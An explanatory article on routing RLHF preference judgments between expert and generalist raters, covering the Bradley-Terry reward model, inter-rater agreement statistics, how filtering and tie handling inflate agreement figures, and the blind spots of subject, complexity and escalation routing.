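# Expert and generalist raters in RLHF: routing difficult preference judgments, and the evidence on rater agreement

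## What does it mean to route a preference judgment?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a rule, such as whether a story is engaging or an explanation suits a beginner. People can often judge these qualities, but no program can check them reliably. Lambert (2025) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

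In a preference comparison, a rater judges two answers to the same prompt. Most raters are generalists, whom a developer or its contractor hires for general ability and trains on written guidelines. Others are experts, chosen for a degree, a licence, work experience or a tested skill in the subject. Experts are scarcer and usually more expensive, so a developer with access to both has to decide which comparisons to give to each. Routing means assigning a comparison to a rater or pool of raters based on triage, an estimate of how hard the comparison is.

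### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert treats the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) as canonical. The researchers used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote sample answers for a language model to imitate. The model then produced between four and nine answers to each prompt (a user's question or instruction), and a contractor ranked them. Each ranking yielded between six and thirty-six pairwise comparisons.

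The team used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second language model that scores an answer with a single number. In the last step, the first model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the first model close to its starting point, because an answer can score well without being good. Raters take no part in this step, and any mistake they made consistently in their rankings is already part of the score that the algorithm optimizes.

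Developers often repeat the cycle. Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one, which Lambert calls "on-policy" data, so a late batch may reflect the faults of a model that the developer has already replaced. RLHF is also now one of several training stages. Lambert sets it beside the imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program marks the answer right or wrong. Many questions are neither matters of taste nor something a program can mark. For example, whether two medicines are safe together has a true answer, but a free-text reply about it needs a reader who can judge it.

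Forms for recording a choice vary. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, raters chose from six grades, ranging from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or a seventh option if neither answer was valid. They also wrote a sentence or two of justification. On any such form, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one. As Lambert notes, both answers may be wrong, and the model can still learn something from the comparison.

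The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose r_A is 1.5 and r_B is 0.5. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since it depends only on the gap.

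Training compares these predictions with the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. At this score gap, a vote for B affects the scores about 2.7 times as strongly as a vote for A (the slopes of the two penalties are 0.73 and 0.27), so if A is better, one mistaken vote cancels nearly three correct ones.

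Ouyang and colleagues describe the gap between two scores as the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. If one answer is in fact better, and raters pick it with probability p (the label accuracy), many votes on that pair would push the gap towards ln(p / (1 − p)). The better answer scores 2.2 points higher when p is 0.9 and 0.4 points higher when p is 0.6. At 0.5 the scores are level, and below 0.5 the worse answer scores higher. This is an idealisation, because a typical pipeline collects only one or a few votes per pair and the reward model has to generalise across similar pairs. But errors of the same sort on similar pairs add up in much the same way.

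### Two comparisons in a two-tier pipeline

Suppose a parent asks a model to write an invitation to a seventh birthday party on Saturday at three. Answer A is cheerful and gives the day, the time and a phone number. Answer B is stiff and formal, and omits the time. Triage classifies the prompt as everyday writing, so the pair goes to a generalist. The generalist needs perhaps a minute to pick A and mark it "better", and a second generalist would very likely do the same. The comparison goes into the dataset without being shown to a professional writer, because that would add nothing.

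Suppose a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks whether it is safe to start clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Answer A is a three-sentence warning not to combine them, because the antibiotic blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, and the drug can then build up and destroy muscle tissue. It includes advice to call the prescriber before taking the first tablet. Answer B is a longer, warmer and better laid out reassurance that people often take the two together, with advice to take the antibiotic with food. Answer B is dangerously wrong, but nothing in its tone or layout shows the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of cases like this, in which a rater rewards a confident but mistaken answer.

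A two-tier pipeline can send this pair to a pharmacist before anyone has rated it, because the prompt names two medicines or because an estimate of its difficulty is high. It can also let two generalists rate the pair first and send it to the pharmacist if they disagree. The pharmacist then adjudicates between them, in this case picking A and marking it "much better". If both generalists pick B, however, the pair isn't sent to the pharmacist, and the wrong label enters the dataset looking as reliable as the label on the party invitation.

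For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used a general pool of raters and three specialist pools. Specialists needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. Wang and colleagues used specialists because models now receive harder and more varied tasks, and useful feedback on these takes deep knowledge of the subject. They assigned prompts to pools by subject, which is the simplest way to route them but a rough guide to difficulty, since easy coding questions went to software engineers along with the hard ones.

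### Three ways for a comparison to be hard

The drug question is hard because most raters lack the knowledge to see which answer is better. Other comparisons are hard for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and a pipeline that doesn't distinguish between the two kinds will send experts many comparisons that they can judge no better than generalists.

In a near tie, the answers are about equally good, as with two cheerful, complete party invitations that differ only in their opening line. Raters split, or record a tie if the form allows one. Ties are common. *ResponseRank* (2025) includes experiments on MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, and about 26 per cent of the individual judgments in that dataset are ties. Some of these may not be near ties, because a generalist who cannot tell which of two answers about a drug is better may also record a tie.

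A difference is hidden when one answer is clearly better but only someone with the right knowledge can see it, as in the pharmacist's case. Whether a difference is hidden also depends on the rater's time and tools. Wang and colleagues let their raters search the internet but not use language models. A generalist who looked up simvastatin might well find the warning, though this depends largely on whether the rater suspects there is something to look up.

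Preferences diverge when careful raters choose differently because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and which is better depends on how much the reader wants to read. Vague prompts have a similar effect because raters make different guesses about what the user meant. Ouyang and colleagues note that their raters had not written the prompts and could misjudge what the writers meant.

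Zhang and colleagues read samples of disagreements from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, and sorted them by cause, often assigning several causes to one pair. (They use "diverging preferences" more broadly, for nearly any comparison on which raters took opposite sides, including by mistake.) Length played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 and 24 per cent, respectively. On these figures, hidden differences account for a minority of disagreements, and taste accounts for far more. They don't show how common hidden differences are overall, because the samples included only pairs on which raters disagreed, which leaves out any pair where every rater missed the same error.

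A tired rater can also get the party invitation wrong through carelessness. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes mistakes caused by lack of time, attention or care from tasks that people cannot evaluate well. Such mistakes are frequent. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

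Triage is difficult because a near tie, a hidden difference and a diverging preference can all produce the same votes. Suppose ten generalists rate a pair of answers and split five to five. The Bradley-Terry score gap that best fits those votes is zero in all three cases. That is correct for a near tie but badly wrong for a hidden difference, where one answer deserves a much higher score. For a diverging preference, zero is an average of opposite wishes and may not describe any of the ten raters.

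### Why expertise should help mainly with hidden differences

If ten experts replaced the ten generalists, they should also split on the near tie, since there is little difference between the responses. If nine of the ten pharmacists picked the warning on the drug question, the best-fitting gap would go from zero to 2.2, in the right direction. Ten jewellers might agree more than the generalists did on the necklace question, but their agreement would reflect what jewellers like, and the user may not be a jeweller.

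Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws much the same division on philosophical grounds, by asking why a rater's judgment should count. On a factual matter, the judgment is evidence, and its value depends on the rater's credentials. When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, or to let the public decide how a system should behave, special qualifications add nothing and the raters have to be representative, as a panel of pharmacists would not be of patients. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. This would help with the drug answers, because the pharmacist knows whether the advice is safe but has no special standing on how long or warm it should be.

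Taking the majority of several generalist votes may be cheaper than routing a judgment to an expert, and it helps when errors are careless. If three independent raters are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.65. But a fluent falsehood can push each rater's accuracy below one half, and then voting lowers accuracy further. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.35. Xu and Jurgens make the related point that majority voting goes wrong on complex tasks where the experts may be outnumbered.

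The division is not perfectly clean, since an expert may spot a small but real flaw in what looked like a near tie, or know from practice what someone asking a vaguely worded technical question usually wants to know. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists people's inability to properly evaluate systems that surpass them on complex tasks as a fundamental limit of the method, and this limit applies to licensed experts too.

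### The three claims behind routing

The case for sending difficult comparisons to experts rests on three claims, each of which could be false while the other two are true.

- Hard comparisons can be recognised. Triage has to find the hidden differences in particular, and find them without paying an expert to look at every pair. Pharmacists are no use to a pipeline that never sends them the drug question.
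- Experts judge those comparisons better. Their label accuracy has to be higher than the generalists' on the pairs that triage actually sends them, which is a stronger condition than knowing more about the subject.
- The gain is worth the money and the time. The fair comparison is with what the same budget would have bought otherwise, such as several more generalist comparisons for each expert one, and the benefit has to reach the reward model and the answers that users eventually read.

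## What do agreement figures measure, and what can they hide?

Routing hard comparisons to experts helps only if experts judge them more accurately than generalists do. To measure accuracy directly, researchers have to know which answer is better, and most preference datasets have no answer key. Measuring inter-rater agreement requires only a second rating of the same pair, so dataset papers usually report agreement instead. Agreement can be indirect evidence of accuracy, but only under conditions that hard comparisons often fail to meet. Agreement figures also depend heavily on how researchers treat ties, rare labels and outlying votes.

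### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgment. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, with these results:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 pairs. That sounds high, but two people who never read the answers would still agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this:

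kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if the raters chose independently, each at their own usual rate. Rater 1 picks A 60 per cent of the time and rater 2 picks it 50 per cent, so by chance both would pick A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent of pairs and both would pick B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. P_e is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

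P_e, the agreement expected by chance, is calculated rather than observed. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that it follows from a model of how raters would assign labels if their choices were unrelated, and that other agreement statistics use different models.

### Grades, scores and larger groups of raters

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when raters grade how much better an answer is. Quadratic-weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the form that *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on classifying the data that software handles, sets out, the credit for grades s_k and s_l is

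w = 1 − ((s_k − s_l) / (s_max − s_min))²

On a form with six grades, scored from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better) with no zero, quadratically weighted kappa gives no credit to two raters at opposite ends. If one rater marks A as slightly better and the other marks B as slightly better, they are two points apart on a six-point range and get a credit of 0.89. Two raters get the same credit if one marks B as slightly better and the other marks B as much better. A basic Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from which answer won, so only the disagreement over the winner gives it conflicting labels. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even if raters often split over the winner of close pairs.

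Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can set the distance between any two labels, include any number of raters, and leave gaps where a rater skipped an item. For the table above, alpha is 0.598. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these statistics, James (2026) calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item. The two can differ slightly, though, because alpha estimates chance from both raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's labels separately.

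The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as marks out of ten for each answer. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, versions of the ICC that measure consistency ignore the offset, while versions that measure absolute agreement count it as disagreement.

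| Statistic | Suits | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any choice among labels, as a first look | The chance level depends on how many options there are and how often raters use each |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels such as A or B | Can be very low when one label dominates |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered grades | Forgives small disagreements, including some about the winner |
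| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with gaps | Depends on the chosen distance between labels |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Has several versions, which give different values |

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports using weighted kappa instead of alpha because its roughly 1,000 raters seldom worked on the same items, although alpha handles incomplete sets of ratings well. With so many raters, the rows and columns of a kappa table no longer represent two individual people, and the statistic describes the pool as a whole.

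### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose one answer in each pair is in fact better, two raters each pick it with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, solving for p,

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63 per cent implies that each rater is right about 75 per cent of the time (0.755), and agreement of 81 per cent implies 89 per cent. If the raters pick A and B equally often, the same reasoning gives a kappa of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a rater is right. Kappa is then 0.26 at 63 per cent agreement and 0.62 at 81 per cent. Raters who are right about three times in four can therefore produce a kappa that looks poor.

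The figure of 63 per cent comes up often in discussions of RLHF because of *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early assistant. The team let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful and checked agreement only afterwards, finding a "poor" average of about 63 per cent. But this was agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, so there is no reason to assume that both sides were equally accurate. With accuracies p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

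agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The crowdworkers were right 63 per cent of the time if the researchers were never wrong, and about 66 per cent of the time if the researchers were right 90 per cent of the time. The same agreement figure therefore fits different levels of crowdworker accuracy, depending on how accurate we assume the researchers were.

The formula also has a second solution. Raters who are right only 24.5 per cent of the time agree as often as raters who are right 75.5 per cent of the time, because the formula counts shared errors the same as shared correct answers. It is safe to ignore this solution for everyday comparisons, but it may be the correct one when a response is fluent but false.

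### When raters share a mistake

A hypothetical batch contains 100 comparisons. Eighty are everyday pairs, like the birthday invitations, on which each generalist is right with probability p = 0.9. The other 20 resemble the simvastatin question, on which four out of five generalists choose the wrong answer, so p is 0.2. The raters work separately.

| | Everyday pairs (80) | Drug pairs (20) | Whole batch |
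|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 68% | 79% |
| Accuracy the formula implies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

On the drug pairs, the raters agree about two-thirds of the time, and nearly all of that agreement is on the wrong answer. The formula therefore gives their error rate as their accuracy. It also overestimates their accuracy on the whole batch, where agreement of 79 per cent would not alarm a developer.

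The formula fails because it assumes that the two raters' errors are independent. In a mixed batch they are not, because an error by the first rater suggests that the pair is misleading and that the second rater will probably err too. Uneven difficulty causes some of this bias even if no answer fools a majority of raters. If p is 0.95 on half the pairs and 0.5 on the rest, agreement is 70 per cent and the formula gives 0.82, but the true average is 0.725.

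*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that crowdworkers often preferred answers that included web links, even when the links did not work. The researchers call these links one of the simplest "lies" to debunk, but they had not expected the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. Raters who don't click on the links will tend to agree with each other, even when the answer they prefer has broken links.

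Instructions can have the same effect. If the guidelines told raters to prefer the longer answer, agreement would be almost perfect but would show only that raters can compare lengths. James distinguishes between reliability, which is whether raters apply a scheme consistently, and validity, which is whether the scheme captures what it should. He notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement. He also cites evidence that tight deadlines push raters towards superficial judgments, which may also raise agreement.

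Experts can also agree and be wrong. Pharmacists may agree about the drug pairs because they know the interaction or because they all learned the same outdated rule. James warns that uniform groups of experts can agree closely while amplifying shared biases. To tell knowledge from shared error, a study needs an outside standard, such as comparisons that a reference text or a later test can settle. Where the better answer is a matter of taste, as with the gold or silver necklace, p has no meaning.

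### When one label is rare

Another problem is that chance-corrected measures of agreement can differ widely when nearly every item gets the same label. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently assessed the same criticisms, 908 in all. The two scientists agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether a criticism was correct. Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, while Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.82.

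The scientists judged most of the criticisms to be correct. If the first and second scientists used the label "incorrect" about equally often, the published figures imply a split close to this:

| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First scientist: correct | 743 | 64 or 65 |
| First scientist: incorrect | 64 or 65 | 36 |

Each scientist then marks about 89 per cent of criticisms as correct, so Cohen's model predicts chance agreement of 0.89² + 0.11², or about 80 per cent. Observed agreement, at 85.8 per cent, is less than six points higher, so kappa is small. AC1 takes chance agreement between two labels to be 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items that get one of the labels. This is 50 per cent when the labels are balanced and falls towards zero as one label becomes more common. Here it is about 20 per cent, far below the observed agreement, so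 AC1 is high. On a widely used verbal scale, the same judgments show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

The low kappa reflects the two scientists' poor agreement about which criticisms were incorrect. At least one of them called roughly 165 criticisms incorrect, but both did so for only about 36 of those, or 22 per cent. They agreed well about which criticisms were sound, but agreement about the incorrect ones matters more when a check is meant to catch rare errors, as it is when a pharmacist reads drug answers. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because the labels are so skewed, and many statisticians regard a low kappa at high agreement as a paradox. However, *Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so does not repair the original measure.

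Kappa also changes a great deal with small changes in the data. Agreement was 84.7 per cent, with a kappa of 0.12, for criticisms written by human reviewers, and 87.6 per cent, with a kappa of 0.47, for those written by AI systems. Percent agreement differed by only about three points, but a reader who saw only the kappas might conclude that the scientists found the AI criticisms far easier to judge.

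Weighted kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two raters scored the form of the summaries. They gave identical scores 78.6 per cent of the time and were never more than one point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

This mostly doesn't affect simple preference comparisons, because which answer appears as A is usually arbitrary and raters pick each about equally often. It does affect ratings where raters mark answers as correct or safe, or score a quality that almost every answer has. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, and their weighted kappa was 0.43 even after extensive filtering. Helpfulness scores varied about twice as much, and their weighted kappa was 0.79. Raters may find coherence harder to judge, but having few incoherent answers would lower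 kappa on its own.

### How filtering raises kappa

Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with all the raters' votes left in. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.878 for a companion dataset. The raters produced both sets of judgments in the same task, scoring each answer separately and then saying which they preferred and by how much. Most of the difference between the two kappas comes from what the researchers removed before calculating the second.

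Some of it comes from the format. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one answer's helpfulness score from the other's, so a rater who gave both answers the same score counted as having no preference. The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to choose a winner unless neither answer was valid. The fair comparison is therefore within the second dataset, where kappa rose in two steps:

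| Stage of *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest votes per pair, then drop pairs where these still span more than two points | 0.843 |
| Also drop pairs whose average vote rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Three to five raters judged each pair. The first step removed pairs whose three closest votes were too far apart. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pair with votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3, which was removed because the three closest votes, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This rule removed about 10 per cent of pairs, and 22 per cent of those remaining had an average that rounded to zero. The final dataset contains 7,118 pairs.

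Keeping only the closest votes would raise agreement even if the votes were random. If five raters each tossed a coin to choose between A and B, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest votes would give perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is smaller on a six-grade scale, but it remains.

Filtering may still improve a training set. It can remove careless votes, and a developer may prefer not to train on pairs whose winner is in doubt. But it is often impossible to separate this benefit from the effect of selection. Wang and colleagues report that kappa for the separate helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Along the way they clarified the guidelines, which may have made raters more consistent, but they also kept only the three closest scores, removed scores from raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped the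 most contested pairs. They and their contractor discarded about half of all the annotations. Removing raters who often disagree with others is sensible when those raters are careless, but the same rule would remove a pharmacist who kept noticing what generalists missed.

Removing a small share of disputed items can raise an agreement figure substantially. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students compared 720 pairs of answers, with two students judging each pair. Dropping the 13 per cent of pairs with the widest disagreements raised the weighted kappa for which answer was better from 0.40 to 0.64. The students also scored the same answers one at a time, and the items they disagreed about most were mostly different from those in the comparison task. This kind of filter therefore does not simply remove a fixed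 set of ambiguous questions.

Filtered figures are also less useful for routing, because they leave out the contested pairs that a two-tier pipeline might send to an expert. A kappa calculated without those pairs measures only how well raters agree on the rest.

### What a report has to state

Two agreement figures are comparable only if both reports specify the statistic, the filtering, how ties were treated, what the raters were judging, and how many raters judged each item.

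Leaving out ties can be enough to turn a mediocre agreement figure into a good one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions. On the first turn of each conversation, they agreed 63 per cent of the time with ties counted as a third option and 81 per cent with ties left out. Random choice would give 33 and 50 per cent. Leaving out ties reduced the number of votes from 721 to 479, so the higher figure covers only comparisons on which both raters had a preference. The two-way accuracy formula suits only the higher figure, which implies 89 per cent accuracy, but that estimate doesn't extend to the pairs that raters called ties.

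Some studies count a tie as agreeing with either choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 59 per cent agreement on a strict count and 81 per cent on this lenient one. Their students picked one answer 43 per cent of the time, the other 37 per cent, and neither 20 per cent. Raters choosing at random at those rates would agree 36 per cent of the time on the strict count and 68 per cent on the lenient one, so the lenient figure is much less impressive than it looks.

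Agreement figures depend on the mix of items, because raters agree more on pairs with an obvious winner. Wang and colleagues removed prompts containing code from HelpSteer2 because the raters had no coding expertise. An agreement figure for software engineers judging code would therefore cover items that the generalists' figure leaves out. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when giving a single overall preference. With no change in expertise, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately.

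Scores averaged over several raters are more reliable than one rater's scores, so an agreement figure depends on how many raters it covers. If the ICC for a single rater is 0.40, the standard formula gives 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77 for the mean of five. Reporting only the 0.77 makes individual raters look much more reliable than they are. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, used 468 online workers, an average of 5.2 per answer. Its alpha of 0.320 compares each worker with the mean of the others, so it is probably higher than a comparison between two individual workers.

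The precision of an agreement figure depends on the number of items, so James recommends a confidence interval. Anthropic's comparison of researchers and crowdworkers used 320 samples. At that size, an agreement of 63 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the accuracy implied by the equal-raters formula could be from 0.70 to 0.80.

Missing details of this kind make the best-known public figures hard to use as evidence about expertise. For MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268. Four raters judged each pair, they could record ties, and the figure includes contested pairs. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which drew partly on specialist pools, Wang and colleagues report 0.890. Raters could not record ties, and the team had removed outlying votes and pairs with high disagreement. These two figures cannot show how much of the gap, if any, is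 due to the specialists.

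## How are comparisons sorted and assigned in practice?

Routing designs differ mainly in when they sort comparisons and what information they use. A developer can choose the rater from the prompt alone, before anyone has voted, or collect generalist votes first and then send only some of the pairs to an expert. There are four basic designs, and a developer can combine them.

| Design | What triage looks at | Decision rule | Output |
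|---|---|---|---|
| Subject routing | The topic or language of the prompt | Send the pair to the pool with matching credentials | Expert labels on every pair in the subject |
| Complexity routing | A score for how demanding the prompt is | Send the pair to an expert above a cut-off | Expert labels on the most demanding prompts |
| Escalation | Two or more generalist votes | Send the pair to an expert if the votes differ | Generalist labels where they agree, expert labels where they split |
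| Sampled review | Finished generalist labels | Show an expert a random share of them | Corrected labels in the sample, and an error estimate for the rest |

### Routing by subject and credential

In subject routing, the developer sets up pools of raters, decides what a rater needs to join each one, and sorts prompts by topic. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is a well-documented example, with 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The contractor Scale AI recruited raters for the General, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and Code pools, and another contractor, Translated, recruited them for the Multilingual pool. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five independent ratings of each pair.

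| Pool | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Weighted kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | The contractor's basic standard | 0.896 |
| STEM | 4,918 | A degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The qualifications required of specialists were fairly modest. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, a companion paper on written feedback for the same prompts and answers, give an undergraduate degree in a related field as an example of a sufficient qualification. They don't say whether biology questions went to biologists, so STEM raters may often have judged questions outside their own field.

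Raters also did some of the sorting themselves. The guidelines told everyone outside the Code pool to skip any task that required non-trivial code or had it in either answer. This rule catches cases that sorting by prompt would miss, such as a statistics question that one model answers with a Python script. It works because raters who can't read code can still recognize it, whereas a generalist comparing two fluent answers about simvastatin has no similar cue that the task needs an expert.

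Raters would not have given a final judgment on the simvastatin question, because the guidelines told all four pools to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The dataset therefore contains little or no evidence about the subjects where an expert's judgment might matter most to a user.

Subject routing sends easy coding questions to software engineers, but it can also send difficult comparisons to generalists, which is harder to notice. The general pool receives everything that the developer didn't think to separate, which can include pairs that require knowledge of music theory or the rules of a sport. Nobody checks these pairs for hidden differences because the sorting rule has already classified them as ordinary.

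### What the kappas by pool can show

Wang and colleagues calculated the kappas in the table after filtering. They removed any pair that at least one rater had marked "neither response is valid". They filtered the rest as in HelpSteer2-Preference, keeping the three ratings closest to each other and dropping pairs where those three were still far apart.

If five STEM raters give a pair −3, 1, 2, 2 and 2, the three closest ratings are the 2s, so the pair enters the dataset with a label of 2 and the −3 has no effect. Wang and colleagues defend this because, in their own reading of early feedback, outliers tended to be mistaken. Their example is a rater who calls a response slightly helpful when four others call it perfectly helpful. They may well be right most of the time, but the same pattern appears when one rater has found an error that the other four missed. In that case the filter settles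 the disagreement in favour of the majority instead of escalating it to an adjudicator.

The three English-language pools have almost identical kappas. Specialists may agree about technical answers as much as generalists agree about everyday ones, or the filter may have made the kappas similar by removing wide disagreements from every pool. Unfiltered kappas for each pool would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only filtered ones.

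The Multilingual pool's lower weighted kappa probably reflects a narrower spread of grades rather than worse raters. Its raters gave more cautious grades, and the standard deviation of its final labels was 1.70, against 2.04 for the General pool. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement among raters with the spread of their grades, so the same amount of disagreement produces a lower kappa when the spread is narrower. A rough measure of absolute disagreement, (1 − kappa) multiplied by the variance of the labels, is 0.41 for the Multilingual pool and 0.43 for the General pool. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

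Generalists and specialists never rated the same item, so these figures cannot show what expertise added. The pools also differed in many ways besides expertise. The General and STEM prompts came from one collection of user conversations and the Code and Multilingual prompts from another. Code raters had extra instructions to consider comments and coding style. About 57 per cent of the General pool was in the United States, compared with 25 per cent of the Code pool.

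The written justifications are only weak evidence of what specialists attended to. Words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", appear in 62 per cent of STEM justifications and 49 per cent of General ones. But science questions call for more attention to correctness whoever is judging, so generalists might have written similar justifications for the same pairs.

### Routing by the complexity of the prompt

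A developer can sort prompts by complexity instead of topic, using a language model to score each prompt and sending those above a cut-off to experts. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had one of NVIDIA's own models score prompts for complexity from 1 to 5, then sampled equally from each level but gave the highest double weight. But they sent all the selected prompts to the same pool of raters, regardless of score.

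Teams could use the same score to assign raters, though the cut-off would greatly affect the cost. HelpSteer2's weighting puts a third of the prompts at level 5, the top level, and a sixth at each of the others. Experts would rate a third of the pairs if they were sent only level 5, and half if they were sent levels 4 and 5.

The main weakness of routing by a complexity score is that a demanding prompt can have answers that are easy to judge. A generalist can check whether a wedding timetable satisfies eight constraints. The simvastatin question is one line long with a single requirement, so routing by complexity could easily leave it with generalists. A score trained to predict how hard the answers are to judge might work better.

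### Escalation and its blind spot

Escalation spends expert time only where generalists have disagreed. In its simplest form, with a choice of A or B:

```
for each pair:
    vote_1 = rate(pair, generalist_1)
    vote_2 = rate(pair, generalist_2)    # without seeing vote_1
    if vote_1 == vote_2:
        label = vote_1
    else:
        label = adjudicate(pair, expert)
```

The weak point is the fourth line. Two matching votes end the process whether they are right or wrong. The hypothetical batch from the discussion of agreement figures shows how much this can matter. It has 80 everyday pairs, on which each generalist is right with probability 0.9, and 20 drug pairs, on which each is right with probability 0.2. On average, the votes come out like this:

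| | Everyday pairs (80) | Drug pairs (20) | Whole batch (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, label accepted | 64.8 | 0.8 | 65.6 |
| Split, pair goes to the expert | 14.4 | 6.4 | 20.8 |
| Both wrong, label accepted | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |

The expert sees about 21 pairs, more than two-thirds of which are everyday pairs that one generalist mislabeled. About 13 of the 20 drug pairs enter the dataset with the wrong label and nothing to indicate the error.

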